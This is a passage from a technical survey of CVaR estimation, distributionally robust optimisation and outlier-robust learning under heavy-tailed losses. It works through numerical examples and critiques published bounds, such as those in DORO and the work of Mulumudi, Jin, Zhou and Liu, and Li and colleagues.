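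A moment bound can put the cut-off far higher than necessary. *Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards* (2019) shows that discarding losses above a level b, where b is higher than the VaR, lowers CVaR by at most M/(α·b^λ). For this bound to guarantee a reduction of at most 0.5 in the running example, with λ = 0.5 and M = 4, b must be at least 102,400. The actual reduction is 80/b, so b = 160 is enough. The bound is looser because it must hold for every distribution with the same moment, including those whose extreme losses all lie just above the cut-off.

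### How much the estimated threshold matters

An error in the threshold has little effect on the plain estimate, because the Rockafellar-Uryasev expression is flat at its minimum. In the running example at α = 0.025, using a threshold of 7 instead of the VaR of 6.32 raises the expression only from 12.65 to 12.71.

Holland and Haress's estimator lacks this protection. It adds up the losses above the threshold and divides by α, even if the share of losses above it is not α. At a threshold of 7, the estimator converges to 11.43, which is 10% too low. Their error bound therefore has a separate term for the threshold, of the same order in n as the term for the tail average.

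For the plain estimate, Mulumudi and colleagues prove a general version of the flatness argument, which they call a Bahadur-Kiefer expansion. When exactly a share α of losses lies above the VaR, the estimate's error equals the error in the mean excess over the true VaR, divided by α, plus a smaller remainder that comes from having to estimate the VaR.

The size of the remainder depends on how much probability lies near the VaR. Suppose the probability within distance u of the VaR, on either side, behaves like u^κ for some κ of at least 1. An ordinary positive density gives κ = 1, and larger values mean losses near the VaR are scarcer. Up to logarithmic factors, the threshold error shrinks like n^(−1/(2κ)) and the remainder like n^(−(κ+1)/(2κ)). The remainder is therefore of order 1/n at κ = 1. At κ = 3, the threshold error shrinks only like n^(−1/6), but the remainder still shrinks like n^(−2/3).

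The main part never shrinks faster than 1/√n, so it dominates in large samples whatever κ is. According to the paper's exponents, a heavier tail makes the main part shrink more slowly but doesn't change the remainder's rate. The threshold therefore matters less to the value of CVaR when tails are heavier, although the paper calls the threshold term essential in that case.

A gap in the distribution violates the condition for every κ. Let the loss be 10 with probability 0.025 and 1 otherwise, and take α = 0.025. The CVaR is 10, and every threshold from 1 to 10 attains the minimum. A sample of 1,000 with 30 losses of 10 gives a threshold of 10 and an estimate of 10. With 20 such losses, the threshold falls to 1 and the estimate to 8.2. The main part alone would give errors of +1.8 and −1.8 for these two samples. In the first sample, the remainder is −1.8 and cancels the main part.

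Such a jump can disturb training even when the estimate hardly changes, because it alters which examples lie above the threshold and so contribute to the gradient.

### Choosing the wrong model

With bounded losses, a clear gap between two models protects the choice between them. *Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning* (2020) compares a model whose loss is always ½ with one whose loss is 1 with probability (1 + ε)/2 and 0 otherwise. The sample CVaR favours the second, worse model with probability at most

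exp(−n·(ε + 1 − α)²/2).

For n = 100 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.61 at α = 1, where the two CVaRs differ by only 0.05. At α = 0.5 they differ by 0.5, and the bound is about 15 in a billion. Prashanth and colleagues get a similar exponential guarantee for picking the best of several light-tailed options by repeatedly dropping the one with the highest sample CVaR.

The plain estimate loses this protection when tails are heavy. Suppose model A has the running loss, with a CVaR of 12.65 at α = 0.025, and model B has a constant loss of 15. In a sample of 100,000, one loss above about 5,900 adds more than 2.35 to A's estimate and usually makes B look better. A loss that large occurs in about one sample in 350. With a million observations, the loss must exceed 59,000, which happens in about one sample in 3,500. The probability of a wrong choice therefore falls only as 1/n, and removing a single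 observation would reverse most of the wrong choices.

Proposition 4.11 of Mulumudi and colleagues gives a version for distributions with a finite moment of order 1 + λ and no higher one. The loss Z is positive for slightly less than a share α of the data. Model A's loss is Z. Model B's loss is higher than A's by a constant when Z is positive, except when Z lies between n and 2n, where n is the sample size. There it is lower by an amount proportional to n. For all large n, A has the lower CVaR by a fixed margin. But if exactly one observation lands between n and 2n, B's advantage on it outweighs its disadvantage on the rest of the sample, and B is chosen. Replacing that observation with zero makes A the choice again.

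The probability of such a flip is at least of order n^(−λ)/(log n)². Ignoring the logarithm, ten times as much data reduces this lower bound by a factor of 3.2 at λ = 0.5 and 1.6 at λ = 0.2. Model B changes with n, so the proposition does not describe a fixed pair of models as the sample grows, but the comparison with a constant loss of 15 shows that a fixed pair can behave the same way. The proposition also contradicts the paper's own bounds for training on the plain estimate, for both finite and infinite classes. Those bounds contain log(1/δ), which would make a mistake of fixed size exponentially unlikely.

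The flip is a limit of the plain estimate, though the paper presents it as a fundamental limit on choosing models by sample CVaR. In the comparison with the constant loss of 15, clipping all losses at 100 brings the probability of a wrong choice at n = 100,000 below 10⁻¹⁷, by Bernstein's inequality. Clipping at (M·n)^(1/(1+λ)) also prevents the flip in the paper's own construction. For large n this cut-off is far below n, so both models get the same clipped loss on the decisive observation, and A does better on the others.

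Clipping can also lead to choosing the wrong model. A model whose loss is 5, except for a loss of 10,000 in one case in 100,000, has a CVaR of 9.0 at α = 0.025. With losses clipped at 100, its CVaR is 5.04, so it looks better than a model with a constant loss of 7. The plain estimate would often lead to the same mistake at n = 100,000, because 37% of samples of that size contain no loss of 10,000.

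## What does a divergence ball around the sample guarantee?

Every distribution in a KL, χ² or polynomial divergence ball around a sample is a reweighting of the observations. If the sample contains no loss of 10,000, no distribution in the ball assigns positive probability to one. The ball can still support a guarantee, but the guarantee depends on how the radius changes with the sample size n.

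A user who expects deployment data to differ from the training data should keep the radius fixed, because more training data does not remove that difference. If both come from the same distribution, the only concern is sampling error, and the radius can shrink like ρ/n for some constant ρ. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* makes this distinction and notes that the two procedures are otherwise identical.

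Shrinking and fixed balls require different moments, however. In a shrinking ball, all density ratios stay close to one, so only the curvature of φ at one matters, and the guarantee needs a finite variance for every smooth φ. A fixed ball allows large ratios, so the required moment depends on how fast φ grows.

### The sample maximum is a ceiling

The worst-case mean over reweighted samples is a weighted average of observed losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Enlarging the ball beyond a KL radius of log n, or a χ² radius of n − 1, has no effect, because the ball already contains the distribution that puts all its weight on the largest loss.

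The ball also never contains a continuous true distribution. Such a distribution puts all its probability outside the n observed points, so its KL and χ² divergences from the sample are infinite and its total variation distance is 1. Shyamalkumar and Wang (2026) give this as their reason for using Wasserstein distance in *Robust Optimal Portfolio in a Mixture Setting with Partial Ambiguity*. Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must move, so it allows unobserved outcomes.

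In the running example, the largest of n losses has a median of about 1.2·√n, or 38 for a sample of 1,000. A sample whose largest loss is 38 gives no information about losses above 38, which contribute 0.05 to the true mean but 2.1 to the true CVaR of 12.6 at α = 0.025.

The ceiling also makes infinite worst cases look finite. In a total variation ball restricted to observed points, the opponent moves the lowest share r of losses to the largest observed loss. In a KL ball, the opponent can move probability from all other points to that maximum, which gives the lower bounds on the worst case in the last column.

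| Sample size | Median largest loss | Increase in mean, total variation, r = 0.01 | Increase in mean, KL, r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 38 | 0.37 | at least 0.26 |
| 100,000 | 380 | 3.8 | at least 0.85 |
| 10,000,000 | 3,800 | 38 | at least 4.5 |
| True distribution | no limit | infinite | infinite |

With 1,000 observations, the worst-case mean under total variation is about 2.4. This figure reflects the sample size more than the risk, though someone might find it reassuring. Repeating the calculation on subsamples of different sizes may reveal that the worst-case mean grows with sample size, but under KL it grows slowly enough to be mistaken for noise.

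### A radius that shrinks with the sample

Let m be the average of the sample losses and s their standard deviation. For a χ² ball of radius ρ/n around the sample, the Cauchy-Schwarz argument for the true distribution carries over and gives

worst-case mean = m + √(ρ/n) · s.

The opponent achieves this with the weights

wᵢ = 1 + √(ρ/n) · (Lᵢ − m)/s,

provided that none of them is negative, which holds once n is large enough.

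Other smooth divergences give nearly the same result. When the ratio w is near 1, φ(w) is close to ½·φ″(1)·(w − 1)², so a φ with φ″(1) = 2 behaves like χ². For KL and the polynomial divergences, φ″(1) is 1, so the radius that matches the χ² ball is ρ/(2n).

This approximation requires every weight to be close to one. The weight on the largest loss differs from one by √(ρ/n)·(L_max − m)/s, where L_max is now the sample maximum. If the variance is finite, L_max grows more slowly than √n, so this difference vanishes. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, prove the expansion under a finite second moment, with an error that shrinks faster than 1/√n. The expansion holds for all models at once if the parameters lie in a bounded, closed set and a small change in them changes the loss by at most M times as much, where M may vary between examples but has a finite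 second moment.

Total variation does not fit this pattern because its φ has a corner at one. A radius of ρ/n allows the weight of only ρ observations to move. If the loss is bounded, this adds an amount of order 1/n to the mean loss, which is too little to cover a sampling error of order 1/√n.

The expansion has the form of a textbook confidence bound, m + z·s/√n with z = √ρ. Setting ρ = 2.71 gives z = 1.645, and the true mean then lies below the bound in about 95% of large samples. With 1,000 observations, the χ² radius is 0.0027.

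### A ball that misses the distribution but bounds the mean

The worst case over a ball of reweighted samples can bound the true mean at exactly the intended confidence level, even though the ball contains a continuous true distribution with probability zero. The usual justification for an ambiguity set, that it contains the true distribution with high probability, therefore does not apply. The bound only requires the ball to contain some distribution whose mean is at least the true mean. Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explains the confidence level by connecting the worst case to empirical likelihood, a method that builds confidence intervals by reweighting the data.

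A ball calibrated to contain the true distribution is much larger than it needs to be to estimate a mean. Lam simulated a newsvendor's loss with 30 observations of demand, rounded to k possible values. When the ball was calibrated to contain the true distribution 95% of the time, the resulting intervals contained the true mean in 99.6% of trials at k = 5 and in all trials from k = 10 upwards. This ball allows for errors in k − 1 separate probabilities, although the user only wants to know the mean. When Lam calibrated the radius for the mean alone, the intervals contained the true mean in 94.1% to 95.4% of trials, and the radius at k = 20 was about an eighth as large. With continuous demand, coverage was 91.9% for 20 observations and 94.4% for 80.

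Lam uses Burg entropy, one of the divergences that make the worst case around the true distribution infinite for every unbounded loss. This does not undermine Lam's result, which concerns a shrinking ball of reweighted samples and needs only a finite variance. So Shyamalkumar and Wang's objection matters less for sampling error than for protection against outcomes that the sample lacks.

Training complicates the guarantee because it picks the model that looks best on the sample. To bound the mean loss of every model at once, Lam uses a larger radius that depends on how much the models' losses vary together. The second moment condition is also stronger, because it applies to the largest deviation of any model's loss from its own mean on each example. Duchi and colleagues instead bound the lowest mean loss that any model can achieve, and the smaller radius is enough if only one model achieves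 it.

Dependence between observations also changes the result. For Markov chains, Duchi and colleagues require a finite moment of order above 2, and a higher one if dependence fades slowly. Even then, the ball accounts for the variance of single observations but not for their correlations. If correlations double the long-run variance of the average, an interval designed for 95% coverage achieves only 83%. Duchi and colleagues correct for this by dividing the data into blocks and measuring how much the answer varies between blocks.

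### What an infinite variance takes away

Training with a shrinking ball can still find the best model eventually, even without a finite variance. Duchi and colleagues prove this under essentially the conditions that ordinary training needs, with slightly more than a first moment. However, the theorem no longer provides the confidence level.

The running example is a borderline case because its second moment diverges only logarithmically. The error of the sample mean divided by s/√n therefore still tends to a normal distribution, but very slowly. About one sample of 1,000 in twelve contains no loss above 20. Such a sample typically has a mean of 1.90 and a standard deviation of 1.54, so the bound with z = 1.645 is 1.98, below the true mean of 2. More than half of these samples give a bound that is too low, and these failures alone account for most of the 5% that the confidence level allows.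 The missing large losses would have raised both the sample mean and the standard deviation, so the bound adds the least to the sample mean when it is furthest below the true mean.

With a tail index of 1.5, the error of the sample mean and the correction s/√n both shrink like n^(−1/3), but their ratio does not converge to a normal distribution, so a ρ taken from the normal distribution gives the wrong coverage even in very large samples. *Empirical-likelihood-based confidence interval for the mean with a heavy-tailed distribution* (2004) notes that the standard method requires at least a finite second moment and develops an alternative for heavier tails. Intervals based directly on the ratio's limiting distribution are hard to construct because that distribution depends on the unknown tail index.

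### A radius that stays fixed

When the radius stays fixed, the worst-case risk over the ball around the sample estimates the worst-case risk over a ball of the same radius around the true distribution. Jin and colleagues show that this estimate converges if the dual expression for the true worst case is finite throughout a neighbourhood of some choice of its variables. For a polynomial divergence of degree k, this essentially means a finite moment of order p = k/(k − 1).

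*Learning Models with Uniform Performance* also gives a rate. For the model that minimises the sample's worst-case risk, the true worst-case risk exceeds the lowest achievable value by an amount of order

n^(−1/max(p, 2)) · log n.

The paper proves lower bounds that match this up to logarithmic factors. When p is above 2, the rate slows even for a bounded loss because a sample can easily miss a rare failure, which also limits CVaR estimates. If the loss is 1 on an event of probability 1/n and 0 otherwise, a distribution in the ball can give that event a probability of order (1/n)^(1/p). No method can reliably tell whether the worst-case risk is zero or of that order.

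The failure rate in this example can be small. With k = 1.5 and r = 0.01, the opponent can raise a probability of 1 in 10,000 to about 23 in 10,000. A smaller k lets the opponent raise the probability of rare events further, which makes the worst case harder to learn.

The rate can't hold for every loss with a finite moment of order p. At degree 3, p is 1.5 and the rate is about 1/√n. Estimating the worst case in the running example means averaging (L − t)^1.5 over the losses above a threshold t. This quantity has tail index 2/1.5 = 4/3, so its sample average has a typical error of order n^(−1/4). Halving that error takes 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times at the 1/√n rate. A moment of order 1.5 makes the worst case finite, but an error of order 1/√n generally requires a moment of order 2p = 3. For CVaR, where p is effectively 1, the corresponding orders are 1 and 2.

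Zhou and Liu (2026), in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*, assume that every loss is between 0 and M and that the data lie in a bounded region. Their bound uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely a class of models can fit random signs. For a sufficiently simple class, the bound shrinks like n^(−1/(2p)).

| Degree k | Moment order p | Data needed to halve n^(−1/max(p, 2)) | Data needed to halve n^(−1/(2p)) |
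|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 8 times | 64 times |
| 2 | 2 | 4 times | 16 times |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4 times | 8 times |

Zhou and Liu's slower rate comes from their proof, not from a harder problem. They bound the error in the average p-th power of the excess loss at order 1/√n and then take a p-th root, which can turn an error of e into an error of e^(1/p) when the average is close to zero.

Zhou and Liu accept the slower rate to cover more models. The analysis in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance* depends on the number of models needed to approximate the whole class to a given accuracy at every input. For classifiers that label an interval of the real line, this number is infinite, because any two different intervals disagree completely at some point. Zhou and Liu's general theorem handles this class because the class has small Rademacher complexity. But the bound on Rademacher complexity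 that they use for linear classifiers, kernel methods and small neural networks depends on the same kind of count, so it is infinite for intervals.

For the running example, their constants are too large to be useful. With the loss clipped at M = 100, k = 3, r = 0.01, 95% confidence and 100,000 observations, the part of the bound that depends on the confidence level is 420, although the excess it bounds cannot be more than 100. Reducing that part to 1 would take about 7 trillion observations. A smaller radius increases the constant, which grows like 1/r as r falls to zero. Zhou and Liu's experiments with linear classifiers use normally distributed inputs, which are unbounded and so fall outside the theorem's assumptions.

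These rates don't determine which fixed radius to use. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance* calls how to choose φ and the radius an important open question. It suggests splitting the data into dissimilar validation sets, for example by label or by size of loss, and choosing the settings that do well across them. This uses variation within the data as a stand-in for future shifts, so it gives little guidance about losses larger than any observed.

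### A test on the running example

Jin and colleagues tested the same loss as in the running example, with α = 0.025. They drew 1,000 losses and computed the worst-case CVaR over degree-3 balls around the sample. The sample CVaR was 9.792, well below the true value of 12.649. The worst case was 12.622 at radius 0.005 and 12.996 at radius 0.007, the smallest radius they tried at which the worst case exceeded the true CVaR.

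The next table compares some of their results with the exact worst case over the same ball around the true distribution.

| Radius | Worst-case CVaR, ball around the sample | Worst-case CVaR, ball around the true distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.8 | 12.6 |
| 0.001 | 11.2 | 17.0 |
| 0.007 | 13.0 | 22.3 |
| 0.01 | 13.4 | 23.8 |
| 0.1 | 17.1 | 38.5 |

A radius of 0.007 was enough to correct for sampling error in this sample. But the reported 13.0 is far too low to protect against a shift of size 0.007, because a distribution that close to the true one can have a CVaR of 22.3.

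Jin and colleagues could identify the covering radius only because they knew the true CVaR. Someone with only the data could use the 1/n rule, which also applies to CVaR because the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula expresses CVaR as the minimum of an expected value. For a one-sided 95% bound with a degree-3 divergence, the rule gives a radius of 2.71/2,000, or about 0.0014. The experiment's worst case was 11.2 at radius 0.001 and 12.1 at radius 0.003, so the rule would have given a bound below the true CVaR. The rule requires finite variance, which does not hold here, although one failure alone does not refute a 95% rule.

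The covering radius also changes from sample to sample. In a second experiment, Jin and colleagues fixed the radius at 0.02, almost three times the radius that had been enough earlier, and drew samples of 500 to 6,000 losses. With 500 losses, the worst-case CVaR was 8.667 for degree 3 and 9.584 for KL, both below the true CVaR of 12.649. In all twelve samples, the degree-3 worst-case CVaR was below 27.1, the exact worst case around the true distribution at this radius.

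The KL figures in those samples ranged from 9.6 to 44.0, between 1.1 and 1.8 times the degree-3 figures. One could not tell from them that the true KL worst case is infinite. To make the difference visible, the researchers used importance sampling. They drew losses from the heavier-tailed density 1/x², which puts many more points in the far tail, and reweighted them to represent the original distribution. The degree-3 results then stayed between 23.8 and 34.0, while the KL results ranged from 107 to 71,323.

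Importance sampling reveals the problem only when the analyst has a formula for the nominal density, as with a fitted model. With real data from an unknown distribution, the analyst cannot compute the weights or draw extra points from the tail.

Jin and colleagues also propose two separate layers of protection, an outer ball that allows for sampling error and an inner divergence penalty that allows for a misspecified model. The two conjugates apply one after the other, so their growth rates multiply. With degree 3 in both layers, the required moment has order 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. In the running example, this makes the worst case around the true distribution infinite, although either layer alone would keep it finite. Two layers of degree 5 need only a moment of order 1.56, but they exclude more of the heavier-tailed alternatives.

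## What happens when some of the training data are corrupted?

A ball around the sample is built as if every observation were genuine. Real datasets also contain wrong labels, faulty measurements and sometimes points planted by an attacker, and models tend to have high losses on all of these. Robust optimisation gives the most weight to the examples with the highest losses, whereas robust statistics, which has dealt with outliers since about 1960, gives them little or none. Protecting against both distribution shifts and corruption therefore requires reconciling these opposite treatments.

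### What corruption does to CVaR

If one of 1,000 losses is corrupted to a million, the sample CVaR at α = 0.025 rises by about 40,000 and the mean by about 1,000. The effect on CVaR is therefore 1/α, or 40, times as large, and an attacker can make the corrupted loss as large as they like. Mulumudi and colleagues prove that 1/α is the largest possible factor, so if losses change by e on average, CVaR changes by at most e/α.

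Corrupted points also take weight away from genuine ones. If a share ε of the data is corrupted and has very high losses, it receives a share ε/α of the weight in CVaR. With ε = 0.01 and α = 0.025, corrupted points receive 40% of the weight in each training step, compared with 1% in ordinary training. In the running example, the VaR rises from 6.3 to 8.1, so genuine losses between those levels no longer contribute to CVaR. Once ε reaches α, the model trains only on corrupted points.

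How far the trained model moves also depends on the threshold, the VaR. Mulumudi and colleagues calculate the effect of adding one bad point with a tiny weight. The point's gradient contributes, divided by α, only if its loss is above the VaR. But any added point shifts the VaR, and if few losses lie near the VaR, the shift is large and can move the model far too.

Corruption can also make a model look safer. In the running example, an attacker who replaces the largest one per cent of losses with zeros lowers CVaR from 12.65 to 6.97. Discarding large losses cannot repair this, because the attacker has already removed the informative ones.

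### DORO: discard first, then take the worst case

Hashimoto and colleagues had asked whether an algorithm could be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021), short for distributional and outlier robust optimisation, proposed an answer. It assumes that the training distribution is a mixture of the clean distribution P, with share 1 − ε, and an arbitrary distribution, with share ε. The method takes the smallest of the worst-case risks around every distribution that could make up a share 1 − ε of the training distribution. In effect, this discards the share ε of the data with the highest losses and applies ordinary DRO to the rest.

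The training algorithm drops the highest losses separately in each batch. It sorts the batch's n losses under the current model and drops the largest ⌊εn⌋. It then finds the best threshold in the dual formula for the remaining losses and takes one gradient step. Dropped examples stay in the dataset for later batches. Because εn is rounded down, a batch with fewer than 1/ε examples loses none, so ε = 0.005 has an effect only in batches of at least 200.

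For CVaR, a short argument shows what this achieves. The clean distribution is one of the candidates, so the discounted CVaR never exceeds the clean CVaR. It can be lower, but not by much. Every candidate is within total variation distance δ = ε/(1 − ε) of P, so it lacks at most a share δ of P's probability. By Hölder's inequality, the missing part contributes at most ‖L‖ₚ · δ^(1 − 1/p) to the mean, where ‖L‖ₚ is the p-norm under P. Dividing by α gives

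clean CVaR − ‖L‖ₚ · δ^(1 − 1/p)/α ≤ discounted CVaR ≤ clean CVaR.

The model with the lowest discounted CVaR therefore has a clean CVaR within that margin of the lowest possible. The moment bound must hold only under the clean distribution, and only for the model that training selects. The total variation bound has the same exponent but also requires a moment bound for the shifted distribution.

The theorem of Zhai and colleagues has this form. It assumes a non-negative loss whose moment of order 2k is finite under the clean distribution for the selected model. Up to constants, the excess CVaR is then at most

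σ · ε^(1 − 1/(2k)),

where σ is the 2k-norm of the loss. For a χ² ball they require k above 1, and the exponent falls to 1/2 − 1/(2k). With a finite fourth moment, halving the error bound takes a corrupted share 2.5 times smaller for CVaR and 16 times smaller for χ². They also prove that no method can improve either exponent.

The running example has no finite second moment, but the argument above works for any p above 1. With p = 1.5, ε = 0.01 and α = 0.025, the margin is 21.8, which is more than the CVaR itself, while the actual shortfall is at most 5.7. The method returns about 12.65 if all the corrupted points have enormous losses, because it discards exactly those points, and 6.98 if the data are clean, because it then discards genuine losses. The user can't tell from the returned number alone which case applies.

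A second theorem bounds the mean loss of the worst group, assuming a second moment of at most σ² for every model. If the smallest group has share α, the bound is the larger of three times the discounted CVaR and

3σ · √(ε/(1 − ε)) / α.

Even without the theorem, a group of that size cannot have a mean loss above σ/√α. The theorem therefore improves on this bound only if ε is below roughly α/9.

### The experiments of 2021

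Zhai and colleagues first looked for evidence that outliers were the problem. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, DRO was less accurate than ordinary training, and its accuracy jumped up and down between rounds. Five times, they trained an ordinary model and removed the 200 examples with the highest losses, which took out about a fifth of the 5,049 training examples. DRO then became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, DRO deteriorated again, while ordinary training barely changed. The label-flipping test is more convincing, because removing the examples that a model fits worst also removes difficult genuine cases.

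They then compared five methods on COMPAS, on CelebA (162,770 photographs of faces, used to predict hair colour) and on CivilComments (269,038 online comments, some of them toxic). The table gives test accuracy on the worst group, in per cent.

| Dataset | Ordinary | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | χ² | χ² with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
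| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

Discarding raises worst-group accuracy in all six comparisons, though several gains are small relative to their margins of error. For χ² on CelebA, the gain is 0.6 points with margins of 1.8 and 3.2, and average accuracy falls from 83.9% to 82.2%. The clearest improvement is in stability. On CelebA, the standard deviation of average accuracy during CVaR training falls from 11.5 points to 4.0, still well above the 0.7 for ordinary training.

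These results depend on group labels, which the method is supposed to do without. The researchers used the labels to choose α, ε and the final model by worst-group accuracy. They tried several ways of choosing the model without labels, but found none satisfactory and left the problem open.

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, later pointed out that the algorithm has no bound on its error or running time, so it may not find the minimiser that the theorem describes. They also object that the theory does not reduce to the standard results on outliers when the radius of the ball is zero. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds the same discarding step to a Bayesian method and proves that the combined method converges, provided that discarding removes the outliers' influence as the sample grows.

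### Rare cases and corrupted points can look identical

Suppose a speech recogniser has a loss of 1 on 990 recordings and a loss of 50 on the other ten. If someone attached the wrong transcripts to those ten, the clean CVaR at α = 0.025 is 1. If instead the ten speakers have an accent that the model has not learned, the CVaR is (10 × 50 + 15 × 1)/25 = 20.6. The files could be the same in both cases. Any method that sees only the data must give the same answer for both, so in one of them it is wrong by at least 9.8, half the difference between the two values.

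More data of the same kind does not help. Among a million recordings, 10,000 would have a loss of 50, and the two explanations would fit as well as before. Sampling error shrinks as n grows, but this ambiguity depends only on the corrupted share ε.

A tail assumption can rule out one of the explanations. In the second case E[L^1.5] is 4.5. If the analyst assumes that this moment is at most 4, one per cent of genuine recordings cannot have a loss above 45, so at least some of the ten must be corrupt. If the analyst assumes a limit of 5, both explanations remain possible. The conclusion therefore depends on the assumed limit, which the analyst cannot confirm from corrupted data. Checking some of the ten recordings by hand would give better evidence.

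Even with a correct moment bound, corrupted data can leave the clean CVaR ambiguous. An example is the pair of distributions that shows the total variation bound to be exact, with ε in place of the radius. The first distribution has only zero losses, and the second also has rare large ones. If an attacker adds those large losses to data from the first, the result is indistinguishable from clean data from the second. For ε up to α, the two clean CVaRs differ by the full bound, so no estimator can guarantee an error below half of it.

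When the discarded examples are genuine, the people they represent lose the protection that DRO was meant to give them. The earlier model has a loss of 1 on a 90% majority and 5 on a 10% minority, so its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 5. Discarding the highest 2% of losses lowers the reported CVaR to 4.3, and discarding 5% lowers it to 3.1. Discarding 10% removes the whole minority and lowers the CVaR to 1, so the objective provides no incentive to improve the model for them. Because the algorithm selects examples to discard by their current loss, it is especially likely to discard a group that the model has not yet learned.

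CelebA's smallest group contains about 0.8% of the photographs, so ε = 0.01, the value in the stability test, discards more examples than that group has. Worst-group accuracy was highest at ε = 0.005 and fell for larger values. Zhai and colleagues conjecture that about 0.5% of the dataset is noise, but accuracy would follow the same pattern if larger values of ε removed too many genuine minority examples. The worst-group theorem gives no useful guarantee at ε = 0.005, because ε would have to be below about 0.0009.

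### Blocks, a cap and a median

DORO's guarantee concerns the distribution that generates the data, but Mulumudi and colleagues propose an estimator with a guarantee for finite samples. Their guarantee assumes that the loss L on clean data satisfies E[L^(1+λ)] ≤ M for some λ between 0 and 1. The attacker may replace a share ε of the points, but cannot know how the estimator will shuffle them.

1. Shuffle the data and divide them into K blocks of m points.
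2. For a candidate model and a threshold t, compute t + (L − t)₊/α for every example, and replace any value above a cap B with B.
3. Average the capped values within each block and take the median of the K averages.
4. Repeat this for other thresholds and keep the lowest median, which is the CVaR estimate. To train, search over models and thresholds together.

Fewer than a tenth of the blocks can contain more than ten times their share of corrupted points, since otherwise the attacker would need more corrupted points than it has. In the remaining blocks, at most a fraction 10ε of the points are corrupted. Because of the cap, each one can move the block average by at most B/m, so corruption shifts those averages by at most 10εB. Some block averages will still be far off, through corruption or chance, but the median stays reliable as long as they are a minority.

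A lower cap limits the damage from corruption but removes more of the genuine tail. The expression in step 2 has a moment of order M/α^(1+λ), so the cap lowers its mean by at most about M/(α^(1+λ) · B^λ). Balancing this against εB gives the second term of the error bound. Up to constants, and with d for the richness of the model class, the bound is

M^(1/(1+λ)) · [ (d·log n/n)^(λ/(1+λ)) + ε^(λ/(1+λ)) ] / α.

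The first term is the error from having only a finite sample from a heavy-tailed distribution, and it is present with clean data too. The second has the same form as the total variation bound, and by the indistinguishability argument no method can improve its order. Once the corrupted share ε exceeds about d·log n/n, more data bring little benefit. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, this threshold is about 0.1%, ignoring constants.

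The paper's summary of the theorem gives the second term as (M·ε)^(λ/(1+λ))/α, which has the wrong power of M when λ is below 1. Doubling every loss doubles CVaR and multiplies M by 2^(1+λ), so the error bound must contain M^(1/(1+λ)) to double as well. The paper's more detailed statement of the theorem has the correct power.

The median can also underestimate the CVaR when α is small. For a failure probability of 0.001, the proof uses at least 56 blocks, so a sample of 1,000 gives blocks of about 18 points. In the running example at α = 0.025, about 63% of such blocks contain no loss above the VaR. At a threshold equal to the VaR, the median is therefore usually the VaR itself, 6.32, which is half of the true CVaR, and searching over other thresholds can only lower it. Each block needs many more than 1/α points for the median to be informative about the tail.

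Training is harder still, because the version spelled out in the paper tries every model on a grid. With ten parameters and a grid spacing of a tenth of the search radius, the paper's bound on the number of models is about 17 trillion. The paper calls the approach "not directly implementable in high dimensions" and presents it as a statistical result.

### Outliers and Wasserstein balls

Wasserstein balls are another way to combine the two aims. The Wasserstein distance of order p takes the p-th power of the distance that each bit of probability moves, averages it and takes the p-th root. If the ball is centred on a distribution with a finite moment of order p, the growth of the loss with the data determines whether the worst-case mean loss is finite. An opponent with radius ρ can move a share s of the probability over a distance D as long as s·Dᵖ is at most ρᵖ. If the loss grows like D to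 the power q, moving the largest allowed share adds about ρᵖ · D^(q − p) to the mean, which increases without limit as D grows when q is above p. Squared error therefore needs a Wasserstein distance of order 2 or more.

In 2023 Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee combined this distance with total variation. Their outlier-robust version allows up to a share ε of one distribution to be changed before its distance to the other is measured. If a share ε of the training data is corrupted and the clean distribution shifts by at most ρ, the ball around the training distribution contains the distribution the model will face. But the ball also contains the whole total variation ball of radius ε, so an unbounded loss has an infinite worst case. The method therefore needs a moment assumption on the clean data to exclude distributions with heavier tails.

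Li and colleagues argue that this construction suits outliers in future data better than outliers in the training data. Its error bound grows with the dimension of the data. When the Wasserstein radius shrinks to zero, the computable version of the method becomes CVaR at tail fraction 1 − ε, which discards the lowest losses and keeps the outliers. If one per cent of the training examples have a loss of a million, this objective is above 10,000 even for a model whose mean loss on clean data is 2. The objective is a correct upper bound, but minimising it means fitting the outliers.

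Their own method handles the two problems at separate stages. It uses a Wasserstein distance of order 1 and a convex loss that depends on the inputs x through a linear prediction w·x and changes by at most ζ per unit change in that prediction. The absolute, Huber, hinge and logistic losses qualify, but squared error does not. For these losses, the worst-case risk over shifts in the inputs equals the ordinary expected loss plus ρ·ζ·‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is a norm of the model's coefficients. This penalty on the coefficients protects against shifts without giving extra weight to examples with high loss.

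Corruption then affects only the expected loss. The training algorithm repeatedly uses averages of the inputs with bounded weights, which Li and colleagues compute with a robust mean estimator. The estimator finds the direction in which the points vary most, reduces the weight of the points furthest out along it, and repeats. If the variance of the clean inputs is at most σ² in every direction, the final objective is within order σ·ζ·‖w*‖·√ε of the best possible, where w* holds the best coefficients. This holds even if the attacker sees the data before choosing what to replace, and the required sample size grows roughly like d/ε for d inputs. Li and colleagues describe this as the first such guarantee with an efficient algorithm.

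Fang and colleagues also define their ambiguity set without using a ball around the corrupted data. A distribution belongs to the set if, under it, the data have a bounded second moment and every available decision has a mean loss at most a fixed amount above its estimate. They claim guarantees for outlier-corrupted data whenever the estimate of each decision's mean loss has a suitable error bound.

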